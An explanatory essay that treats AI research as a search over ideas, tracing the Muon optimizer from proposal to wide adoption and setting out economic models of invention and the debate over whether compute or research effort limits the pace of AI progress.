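# AI research as a search over ideas: what compute and research effort contribute to its pace

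## What it means to treat AI research as a search

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI systems. Most of it now concerns neural networks, which are large sets of numbers (parameters, or weights) that a training program adjusts using data. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to such a system will help, so they have to make the change, train a model and check the results. For that reason, some economists and forecasters model the field as a search in which researchers try many changes, most fail, and the field keeps the few that work and builds on them. People who study AI disagree about which input, such as compute or research effort, matters most to the speed of this search.

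### One improvement, from proposal to adoption

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the model's error (its loss). The optimizer is the rule for each adjustment. For years the standard choice for large models was AdamW, which sets the step size separately for each weight. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a different rule. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, takes the running average of recent updates, and replaces that average with the nearest matrix that has equal strength in every direction, so that a few directions do not dominate the learning.

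Muon's proposers claimed more than 30% better sample efficiency, meaning less data for the same result, while adding less than 3% to running time. Their evidence came from small models. Jordan and colleagues reported that Muon cut the record time for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 chip, and improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 1.35.

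A group at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then tested Muon at a larger scale. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the gain shrank as the models and the training text grew. To see why, they trained a model of 800 million parameters on about five times the optimal amount of text. Plain Muon was ahead early in training, but some of the model's weights kept growing. They added weight decay, a standard method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW.

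They also noticed that the size of Muon's update depended on the shape of the matrix, so some layers moved too little and others too much. They compared three corrections on a small model, stopping after 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss on unseen text was 2.812 with a uniform correction for every matrix, and 2.789 with each of two corrections that took the matrix's shape into account. They kept whichever of those two needed less computation.

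With both fixes in place, they trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, once with Muon and once with AdamW, whose settings they had tuned beforehand. Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of the training compute. Finally, they used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. At 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored higher on ten of eleven benchmarks, with a wide lead in coding and a negligible one in general knowledge, but lower on a set of reasoning tasks.

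The method failed again at the next scale. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the same company, describes a test on a 53-billion-parameter model in which the attention scores (the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word) rose above 1,000. Scores that high usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes ruin the run. The team judged one existing remedy insufficient, and another did not fit the attention design they had chosen. So they wrote a new one, which shrinks the weights that produce an attention head's scores whenever those scores pass a threshold. They used it to train K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

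By the summer of 2026 Muon was in common use. Kimi (2026) used a version that treats each attention head separately in K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) also used Muon as its primary optimizer, though it reports that a clipping rule drove some of its weights toward zero in early experiments. It is still unclear under which conditions Muon beats AdamW, according to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), which also reports that Muon usually makes fast early progress and then slows down. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon and its relatives were 30 to 40% faster per training step than a well-tuned AdamW, a smaller speedup than the claims it set out to check.

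### Variants, trials and the rule for keeping them

Each change in this history is a variant, meaning one candidate change to an algorithm, a dataset or a training method that someone can try and score. Muon is a variant of AdamW, Muon with weight decay is a variant of Muon, and the three corrections for matrix shape were variants of one another. The K2 team also tried three variants of its training data to help its model learn more from the same encyclopedia text. Ten passes over the raw text gave 23.8% accuracy on factual questions, ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.4%, and a single pass over ten different rewritings gave 28.9%.

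A trial is one run that gives a variant a score. In mathematical models of search, a trial is called a draw because it is treated as a random sample from a distribution of idea quality. This is a simplification. Researchers at Moonshot, for example, chose weight decay because they saw weights growing and it was a known remedy.

The selection criterion is the rule that decides whether a variant stays, and it changed as Muon developed. In a speed contest, it is the time taken to train a small model to a fixed quality. Liu and colleagues used loss per unit of compute across several model sizes, and the K2 team added stability over a very long run. The computation needed to use the model can outweigh all of these. When the K2 team doubled the number of attention heads, the loss fell by 0.5 to 1.2% at every budget they tried. They still dropped the change, because the extra heads raised the computation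 for each answer on long documents by 83%.

The search space is everything someone could change in the recipe. Some parts are small enough to sweep, such as the number of steps in Muon's matrix calculation. Liu and colleagues found that ten steps gave a more accurate matrix than five but no better model. Most of the possible changes cannot be listed. How well a change works also depends on which earlier changes researchers have kept, as with the remedy that did not fit K2's attention design.

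Because trials on large models are expensive, researchers first test ideas on small ones, where they can mistakenly keep ideas that fail at scale or reject ideas that would work. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) gives an example of the first error, from a family of language models that work without attention. Extending Muon to part of a layer's input weights lowered the loss by 0.0076 in a pilot of 200 million tokens. At 2.6 billion tokens, the extended version did worse than the one without the extension, and the gap widened as training went on. The longer runs also used a different collection of text, so length may not be the whole reason. Alex Paino, who worked on the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted by Anson Ho in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.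 Ho also gives an example of the opposite error. Training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, and a lab that tested the idea at that size would have rejected it.

### What goes into the search

Human researchers propose variants, diagnose failures and decide what deserves a larger test. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Kimi says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization, which means rewriting low-level chip code to make it run faster. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents compete to train a small GPT as fast as possible and logged about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at testing many settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas, so they needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

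The remaining input is computing power, and here it pays to keep three uses apart.

Experimental compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for trial runs. For Muon, it covers the 800-million-parameter models, the five-size comparison, the matching version of Moonlight trained with AdamW, and the 53-billion-parameter run that exposed the runaway scores. Final training compute produces a released model, such as K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Inference compute runs an existing model, whether to answer customers or to do research, as when K3 rewrote chip code. These categories overlap somewhat, since Moonlight was both a released model and a test of Muon.

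In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build a model in which final training compute directly raises the capability of the next system, while experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers help produce better algorithms. They cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They found no data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research.

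Research effort here means the combined input of human researchers, AI systems doing research and experimental compute. Many estimates count only labour, so their results mean something different. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs into a single figure by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending, so even fast growth in an input barely changes the total if a lab spends little on it.

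### How to measure what comes out

The output of AI research is usually measured by software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, due to better algorithms or data. Counting adopted ideas instead would give a doubling of efficiency the same weight as a 1% gain. Software progress is also called "algorithmic progress", but Ho avoids that label because much of the gain may come from data.

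Suppose that reaching a certain level of capability takes 900 units of training compute today, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. The same capability will take 300 units next year and 100 the year after. A laboratory that still uses 900 units in two years will get what 8,100 units would achieve today. Those 8,100 units are its effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress (900 × 9). If the laboratory also triples its physical compute each year, after two years it will have 8,100 physical units and 72,900 effective units, 81 times what it started with.

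Muon reaches the same loss with 52% of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.9 times. Two independent gains of that size would multiply to about 3.7, more than a year of progress at a threefold annual rate. Published estimates of the real rate differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

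Effective compute assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, which is often false. Some improvements, called scale-dependent, are worth more as training compute grows. The curves that Liu and colleagues fitted suggest that Muon's advantage may instead shrink. Loss falls with compute to the power 0.052 under Muon and 0.054 under AdamW, so AdamW catches up very slowly. Extending the curves to a thousand times the compute, Muon needs about 68% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, instead of 52%. This is weak evidence, because the exponents differ only in the third decimal place and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. But it shows why a single number for the gain from Muon means little without the scale at which it was measured.

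A small model that learns to imitate a larger one can reach an old level of capability with very little compute. This also counts as software progress, although it doesn't help anyone reach capabilities that the larger model lacks.

### The question, and four answers

If the search had ten times the compute, or ten times the researchers, how much faster would it go?

Economists put such questions in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to researchers is 1, ten times as many researchers make the search ten times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5 they make it about 3.2 times as fast, at 0.3 about twice as fast, and at zero no faster. (The factor is $10^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity.) This arithmetic assumes that the elasticity is constant, but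 it may change. For example, a laboratory with many researchers and few chips may gain less and less from each further hire.

Speed here means the growth rate of software efficiency. If a search cuts the compute requirement to a third each year, doubling its speed would cut the requirement to a ninth each year. The search might not hold that pace, since going faster may also use up the easy improvements sooner.

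There are four competing views of what sets the pace of AI research. The first is that compute does, because ideas are plentiful but the chips to test them at a meaningful scale are scarce. The second is that research effort does, so enough extra work by people or AI systems would speed up the search even if the supply of chips stayed the same. The third is that the pace is limited by how far a laboratory can split research among many workers at once, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. The fourth is an evolutionary view, which treats AI research as a population of methods that laboratories copy, alter and abandon. On this view, its pace and direction depend on how much the methods vary and how they are selected.

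The word "evolutionary" has two uses in this field. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that might, for example, hold fifty versions of an optimizer's update rule, make random changes to them, train a small model with each, keep the ten best scorers and repeat. Its operator writes the scoring rule in advance, and one laboratory can run the whole process in a weekend. The evolutionary view of AI research is a claim about the whole field, where nobody writes the scoring rule and selection happens through thousands of separate decisions to adopt or ignore a method. The spread of the Muon optimizer fits that description fairly well. One group published it, another modified it to work at larger scale, and later models use further modified versions. But the published accounts of those modifications describe people diagnosing specific faults and designing fixes, not a program making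 random changes. Whether evolutionary algorithms are good tools for AI research is therefore a separate question from whether the field as a whole evolves.

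## Mathematical models of invention as search

Economists modelled research as repeated sampling decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. They wanted to know why returns to research fall, and how technology can keep improving anyway. Their answers depend on how fast the best draw improves as the number of draws increases.

### Testing sugarcane

The model in Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) began with plant breeding. The paper describes how growers at first relied on rare natural crosses to improve sugarcane. Once breeders learned to make the plant flower, they could grow thousands of seedlings from random crosses, pick the best and multiply it from cuttings. A research station in Barbados released ten important varieties this way between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the station began crossing plants on purpose for desired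 traits, and this new programme yielded 14 important varieties in ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Over the same decade the older programme tested 13,000 seedlings per success.

In Evenson and Kislev's model, each trial of a new crop variety is a draw from a fixed distribution of yields. A breeder runs a number of trials and adopts the best result if it beats the variety now in the fields. Another trial always has some expected benefit, but less than the one before it, and testing stops when that benefit falls below the cost of the trial. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, and they stress that exhaustion is an economic condition, so cheaper trials would start the search again.

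Further progress then requires a change in the distribution, which Evenson and Kislev call basic research. It can raise the average quality of the candidates, widen their spread (as the International Rice Research Institute did by collecting 15,000 rice varieties), or open a new kind of technology to search. Suppose basic research raises the average at a steady pace while breeders run a constant number of trials each year. In the long run, yields then rise at that same pace. Extra testing narrows the gap between what farmers grow and what current knowledge allows, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. On this model, a laboratory that ran ten times as many trials on an unchanging distribution of ideas would get a one-time gain in quality but no lasting acceleration.

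### How the best of N draws grows

Suppose a researcher has made N independent draws. The last one is as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of setting a record is 1/N, whatever the distribution. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. This is about 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million, so the additional 999,000 draws produce only about seven new records.

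How much a record is worth depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common exceptionally good ideas are. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is $e^{-x}$. Whatever the current record, a draw that beats it does so by 1 on average. The Nth draw therefore adds 1/N to the expected best, which gives the formula that Evenson and Kislev use:

$$E[\text{best of } N] = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

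The expected best value is 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. Each further thousandfold increase in draws adds 6.9.

A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so rare ideas can be far better than typical ones. For x of at least 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is $x^{-a}$, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The best of N draws is roughly the value that one draw in N exceeds, so setting $x^{-a} = 1/N$ gives $x = N^{1/a}$. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved that this approximation works for any continuous distribution, apart from a random factor that doesn't grow with N.

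| Distribution | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 | Best grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.2 | 4.9 | $\sqrt{\ln N}$ |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 7.5 | 14.4 | $\ln N$ |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 13.5 | 135 | $N^{1/3}$ |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 56 | 1,772 | $N^{1/2}$ |

The values in the table are best compared along each row. Running a thousand times as many trials raises the best result by half with a normal distribution and about 32-fold with the heaviest-tailed one.

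The choice of units affects whether a tail is thin or heavy. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. AI researchers usually report gains as multipliers, such as 1.9x for Muon, so these gains would have a heavy tail even if their logarithms followed an ordinary exponential distribution.

### Why Kortum needed a heavy tail

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum used this arithmetic to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant while research employment, by his account, grew sixfold in four decades. If each researcher produced inventions at a steady rate, both should have risen.

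Kortum's 1994 working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats a patent as a record, meaning an idea for making some product that is better than every earlier idea for it. The Nth idea drawn has a 1/N chance of being a record, so the number of patents each year is proportional to that year's draws divided by all draws so far. If the number of researchers, and so the number of draws each year, grows by 5% a year, the stock of past draws eventually grows by 5% a year too. The number of patents each year then stays constant even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

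Steady productivity growth also requires the average patent to bring the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology is. Let G(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x. If a draw beats a record of x, the chance that it does so by at least a factor of y is G(xy)/G(x). This chance must be the same for every x. At the lowest value, x = 1, it equals G(y), so G(xy) = G(x)G(y). Only a power function satisfies that equation, which makes the distribution Pareto. Kortum therefore inferred the heavy tail from aggregate data, without measuring the quality of any ideas.

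Productivity growth in his model equals the growth rate of cumulative research divided by a. If cumulative research grows by 5% a year and a is 3, productivity grows by about 1.7% a year.

Kortum's model fits the data only loosely. When he set the parameters to match the growth of research employment and productivity, it predicted that the economy would spend a larger share of its resources on research than it did. Econometric estimates of 1/a were generally below 0.1. With values in that range he could match the research share, but industrial research then accounted for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

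### The idea production function

Most current work on the pace of AI research uses a more compact equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for economic growth in general. Cunningham and colleagues take it as the starting point for their model of AI progress, with labour as the only research input. In a form that allows for other inputs too, it is

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology (for AI, software efficiency), $\dot A$ is how much A improves per year, and R is research effort.

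The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of research speed with respect to research effort at a given level of technology. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the yearly improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the improvement by only 41%, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Jones calls this duplication "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort sustains. If β is 2 the rate falls to a quarter, and if β is 0 it stays the same. β reflects the net effect of earlier discoveries, which use up the easy ideas (Jones calls this "fishing out") but also supply tools for later ones.

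For technology, $A$, to grow at a constant rate, $R^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, where $R$ is research effort. In the long run, $A$ therefore grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $R$. This ratio, $r$, is the returns to research effort. If research effort grows by 10% a year and $r$ is 0.5, technology eventually grows by 5% a year.

An r of 1 matters because AI systems can do some AI research. Suppose that better software raised research effort R in proportion to A, and that nothing else held the work back. The growth rate would then be proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so as A rose it would rise if r were above 1 (λ > β) and fall if r were below 1.

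The same equation follows from a search with a Pareto tail. Let A be the best result so far, so that

$$A = N^{1/a}$$

Each unit of research effort makes one draw per year, so N grows at rate R. Differentiating A with respect to time gives

$$\dot A = \frac{1}{a}\, N^{1/a-1} R$$

Since $N = A^{a}$, the term $N^{1/a-1}$ equals $A^{1-a}$, and

$$\dot A = \frac{1}{a}\, R\, A^{1-a}$$

Apart from the constant 1/a, this is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = a and r = 1/a. λ is 1 because the draws are independent, so a thousand researchers working for one year find as much as one researcher working for a thousand. β is the tail exponent, since a thinner tail makes it harder to beat a good result. (Kortum writes λ for 1/a, which is r here.)

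This restricts r severely. The mean of a Pareto distribution is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Since r is 1/a, returns above 1 would require the average value of an idea to be infinite. With a = 0.8, for example, the average of the draws would keep rising as researchers sampled more, and the best draw would typically make up around a fifth of the total value, however many draws there were.

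With an exponential tail, r falls as trials accumulate. A 1% increase in trials improves the best result by about 0.13% after a thousand draws and 0.07% after a million, and the gain keeps falling towards zero. If researchers draw independent ideas from one fixed distribution with a thin tail, progress fades unless the number of trials grows extremely fast.

### What chips and other industries show

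Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is positive. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher, and measured both factors for a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's article on the working paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

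These figures show that ideas about chips got harder to find, but not that returns were low. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, and research effort had to grow by about 6.8% a year to sustain it. In the long-run formula, r is the ratio of these growth rates, about 5, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues as evidence that the exponent on A, 1 − β, is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. By this arithmetic it is about 0.8 for chips, so the difficulty of finding ideas rose slowly relative to progress.

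Estimates for other fields are quite different. In discussing growth in the whole economy, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of 0.32 for the return on research. In the simplest search model, that corresponds to a tail exponent of about 3.1, which means the distribution has a heavy tail but a finite mean.

Part of the gap comes from the units used to measure output. At 6.8% a year, research productivity takes 42 years to fall eighteenfold. Chip density rose about two-million-fold over those 42 years, but chips did not become two million times as valuable. If their value had grown only as the cube root of density, r would be about 1.7. The value of r for AI also depends on how output is measured, so an estimate for training efficiency may not apply to usefulness.

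An r of 5 for chip density is hard to reconcile with the simplest search model, which would need a tail exponent of 0.2 to produce it. With that exponent, one idea would typically be worth more than all the others combined. Chip making looks more like a long series of improvements that engineers added to one another, and the simplest model leaves this out because it keeps only the best draw.

### Combining old ideas

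Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties. Each successful cross can be used in further crosses, so the supply of possible ideas grows faster and faster. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

Jones put the combinations into Kortum's model. In his version an idea is a recipe and each ingredient is either in it or out of it, so K ingredients make $2^K$ recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and twenty give just over a million. If the quality of each recipe is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected best is 7.5 with ten ingredients and 14.4 with twenty. The logarithm that slowed the search before now cancels against the exponential growth in recipes:

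$$\ln(2^K) = K \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,K$$

The best recipe therefore improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the tail is thin.

The cancellation behind this result requires recipes of every size, not just pairs. Twenty ingredients make 190 pairs, with an expected best of 5.8, and forty make 780 pairs, with an expected best of 7.2, so doubling the ingredients raises the best by only about a quarter.

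In Jones's model, researchers add ingredients according to an equation of the same form as the idea production function, so r can be calculated. If each new ingredient takes the same amount of research, an exponential tail gives an r of 1. A normal tail gives 0.5, because the productivity of the best recipe then grows as the square root of K. If the ingredients already tested make further ones easier to add, r is higher. For example, an exponential tail gives an r of 2 when the yearly number of new ingredients rises with the square root of the number already tested.

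Jones also analyzed other tails. If quality is lognormal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed, the growth rate of the best recipe's quality rises without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, whose tail is much thinner than an exponential one, even combinatorial growth in the number of recipes gives only a fixed absolute gain each year. All of these distributions have a finite mean, so once ideas combine, r can be above 1 without the infinite average that the simplest model needs.

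The number of improvements over time can help distinguish Kortum's model of search from Jones's. In Kortum's model, a steady number of large improvements sustains growth, while in Jones's the improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Kortum relied on the fact that American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to American inventors. Jones calculates that this rise would imply eight times faster economic growth in Kortum's model, which has not happened. Changes in patent law may explain some of the rise, so he also looked at a count of breakthrough patents, identified from their text as new and influential. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3 to 4% a year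 since 1970.

Jones calls the evidence more consistent with his model than with Kortum's, which seems fair. But the evidence covers the whole economy, and counts of patents and papers are poor measures of ideas. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the improvements that laboratories adopt are becoming smaller and more numerous.

### Recognising a good recipe

Jones's result requires someone to find the best of those $2^K$ recipes. With twenty ingredients there are about a million candidates, and each new ingredient doubles the number. Jones addresses this problem by recalling the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream", and suggests that researchers can reject those at a glance. He also points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most of the possible lines of play. In the simplest version of his model,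 the number of recipes that beat the previous best grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so each researcher would have a constant number to study closely.

This defence applies only partly to AI. An experienced researcher can dismiss many combinations without running anything, but some failures are hard to predict, such as the K2 team's finding that one known remedy did not fit their attention design, and a training run is an expensive way to discover them. A laboratory that can afford a thousand runs a year makes a thousand draws a year, however many recipes exist in principle. The best result then follows the ordinary best-of-N rule, so if the distribution of results has a thin tail, the best result grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. Combination raises the returns to research only to the extent that researchers can discard bad recipes without testing them.

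Tests are also imperfect. Evenson and Kislev note that breeders repeat each trial because conditions vary, but leave this variability out of their model. It matters more when many variants are tested. If true quality and measurement error are both normally distributed with the same spread, the highest-scoring variant out of a thousand is, on average, 2.3 standard deviations better than the typical variant. With perfect measurement, it would be 3.2 standard deviations better. An error that changes with scale does more harm, because repeating the test doesn't remove it. The change to Muon that lowered the loss in a pilot run and raised it in longer ones may be an example.

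### Independence and a fixed distribution

The models also treat each draw as independent, but in AI research variants often come in families. For example, Moonshot's three corrections for matrix shape gave losses within 1% of one another. If a thousand variants fall into a hundred families of ten, with nearly identical results inside each family, the search has effectively made only a hundred draws. With an exponential tail of mean 1, its expected best is then 5.2 instead of 7.5. Jones leaves correlated draws for future work, but expects his result to hold if the similarity between recipes fades quickly as they share fewer ingredients.

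But similarity can also help, because researchers can use a good result to decide where to look next. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, studied how a finished combination helps to produce others. They used 38,970 English words made of letters, 56,498 recipes made of ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made of several drugs. For each domain, they counted how many of these items someone could make from a random set of components. Then they turned one combination into a single ready-made component and counted again.

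Treating a combination as a new component usually made things worse, since every new component adds to what the searcher has to sort through. Only 3% of the letter combinations and about 0.015% of the ingredient combinations increased the number of things that someone could make, compared with 44% of the drug combinations. In all three domains, at least 96% of the helpful combinations were complete words, recipes or therapies in their own right. Repeating the step twenty times, each time with the best available pair, multiplied the number of items that someone could make by between 2 and 28. The test uses only items that people had already invented and does not measure their quality, but it suggests that a search that builds on working results is faster than one that samples combinations blindly. Models based on independent draws do not capture this effect.

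The weakest assumption is probably that the distribution is fixed. Jones defends it by treating the distribution as covering every possible technology, past and future. New ideas become ingredients for later ones, so the telephone has to come before the smartphone even though the distribution never changes. Kortum kept his distributions fixed and left out spillovers from one discovery to the next, to keep the model simple. But the sugarcane record contradicts a fixed distribution at the level where researchers work, since the Barbados station's new method at first cut the number of seedlings per success from 13,000 to about 1,800.

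In AI, growth in compute can have the same effect, as training models to reason at length suggests. If bigger models make more ideas useful, the distribution of ideas improves while researchers draw from it. An estimate of r that attributes all of the progress to research effort will then be too high.

Finally, the derivation from search treats research effort as a single quantity, and one unit of it yields one draw. But a trial takes both labour and chips. If a laboratory's chips are all in use, doubling its staff may add no draws, and hiring would then speed up its search only if the larger staff chose better trials. The tail of the distribution determines the value of an extra trial, but not whether a laboratory needs more researchers or more chips to run one.

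## The case that compute sets the pace

People who think compute sets the pace of AI research believe that laboratories are close to the point where every chip is busy and another researcher would only add to the backlog of untested ideas.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains one of the plainest statements of this view, although Forethought, a research organisation, thinks AI systems might be able to keep speeding up AI progress without any more chips. An imagined sceptic in the essay argues that machine learning is empirical: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The sceptic grants that researchers could use their chips more carefully, but says that once they have done so, more researchers will not help much and ideas will keep getting harder to find.

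### Ideas are cheap

In a 2016 essay, Alex Irpan, who works in machine learning, called the field mostly an experimental science with endless variations to try, such as another optimizer or a simpler or more complex model. In his experience, the beauty of an idea had nothing to do with how well it performed. He compared the work to a slot machine, where you either get lucky or pull the lever so many times that you're bound to win. But he acknowledged that people who train enough models learn which changes matter most, a skill now called research taste.

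Ideas still queue for compute at the largest laboratories. According to the notes for the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (Core Memory, 2025), OpenAI's laboratory has 500 people, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, ranks about 300 internal research projects and helps decide which ideas get compute. A list that long fits the claim that ideas are plentiful. It also shows that OpenAI rations compute, but not that good researchers are any less scarce, since any organisation with a budget has to rank its projects.

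Some people who hold this view also point out that AI companies have billions of dollars and could employ many more competent engineers than they do. If engineering time were the main limit, they argue, the companies would already have hired more. This argument is weaker than it looks, because large teams are hard to coordinate and a company may be short of exceptional researchers whom it cannot hire at any reasonable price.

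### From Sutton to the present

The best-known source for this view is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, while the cost of computation kept falling.

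Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and doesn't directly imply that compute limits the speed of the search. But compute could limit it if the best methods are the ones that gain most from scale, because researchers may not be able to recognise them until they have enough chips. Until then, those methods can look worse than their rivals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute", and that it is basically the same as Sutton's. He said that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. Taken literally, this goes further than the claim that chips limit trials, because it implies that searching for better techniques contributes little. That is hard to reconcile with software progress, since a single technique such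 as Muon can roughly halve the compute that training needs. It is more defensible to say that techniques matter a great deal and that finding them takes a great deal of compute.

Researchers at Epoch AI defended that version in a 2026 newsletter essay. They concluded that companies with little compute probably could not make up for a tenfold difference by copying the leaders' discoveries. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, plus the time to find out what works.

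### Five researchers and a thought experiment

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, expected to limit progress. In March 2024, interviewers asked each of them to imagine that compute kept growing at its recent rate, but that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. Labour would rise 900-fold, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies without taking any from experiments.

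Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of research tasks waiting for compute. Another could list many things to improve, including architectures, optimizers and the choice of training data, but said that testing the changes would still take compute.

Overall, they guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious thought that ten years of progress would take four or five, and the most optimistic thought that 60 years of progress would take three. With 900 times the labour, these speedups imply an elasticity of research speed with respect to labour of about 0.1 at the low end and 0.44 at the high end, so even the most optimistic of them expected research speed to increase by a much smaller factor than labour.

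Much of the disagreement was about how much researchers could reduce their use of compute. One researcher expected experiments to go 5% faster if the copies ran each one at the smallest workable scale, while another expected them to go ten times faster. Small experiments are mostly held up by the time it takes to write the code, which abundant labour would shorten. But one researcher warned that results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

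Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so any resulting bias probably raised their estimates. The scenario also favours labour, because it leaves out the chips that real AI researchers would take from experiments. But all five were guessing about a situation that no one has experienced, and they did so before AI agents did much research work.

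### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Spending records are stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. It subtracted the estimated cost of those runs from total R&D compute spending. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI showed to investors, gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed OpenAI spread it over two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in total.

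Epoch then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released from about spring 2024 to spring 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars. The total came to roughly $500 million.

The 90% is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the $5 billion holds up well. GPT-4.5 cost about $130 million using the lowest of those figures and about $1.2 billion using the highest, which is still only about a quarter of the total.

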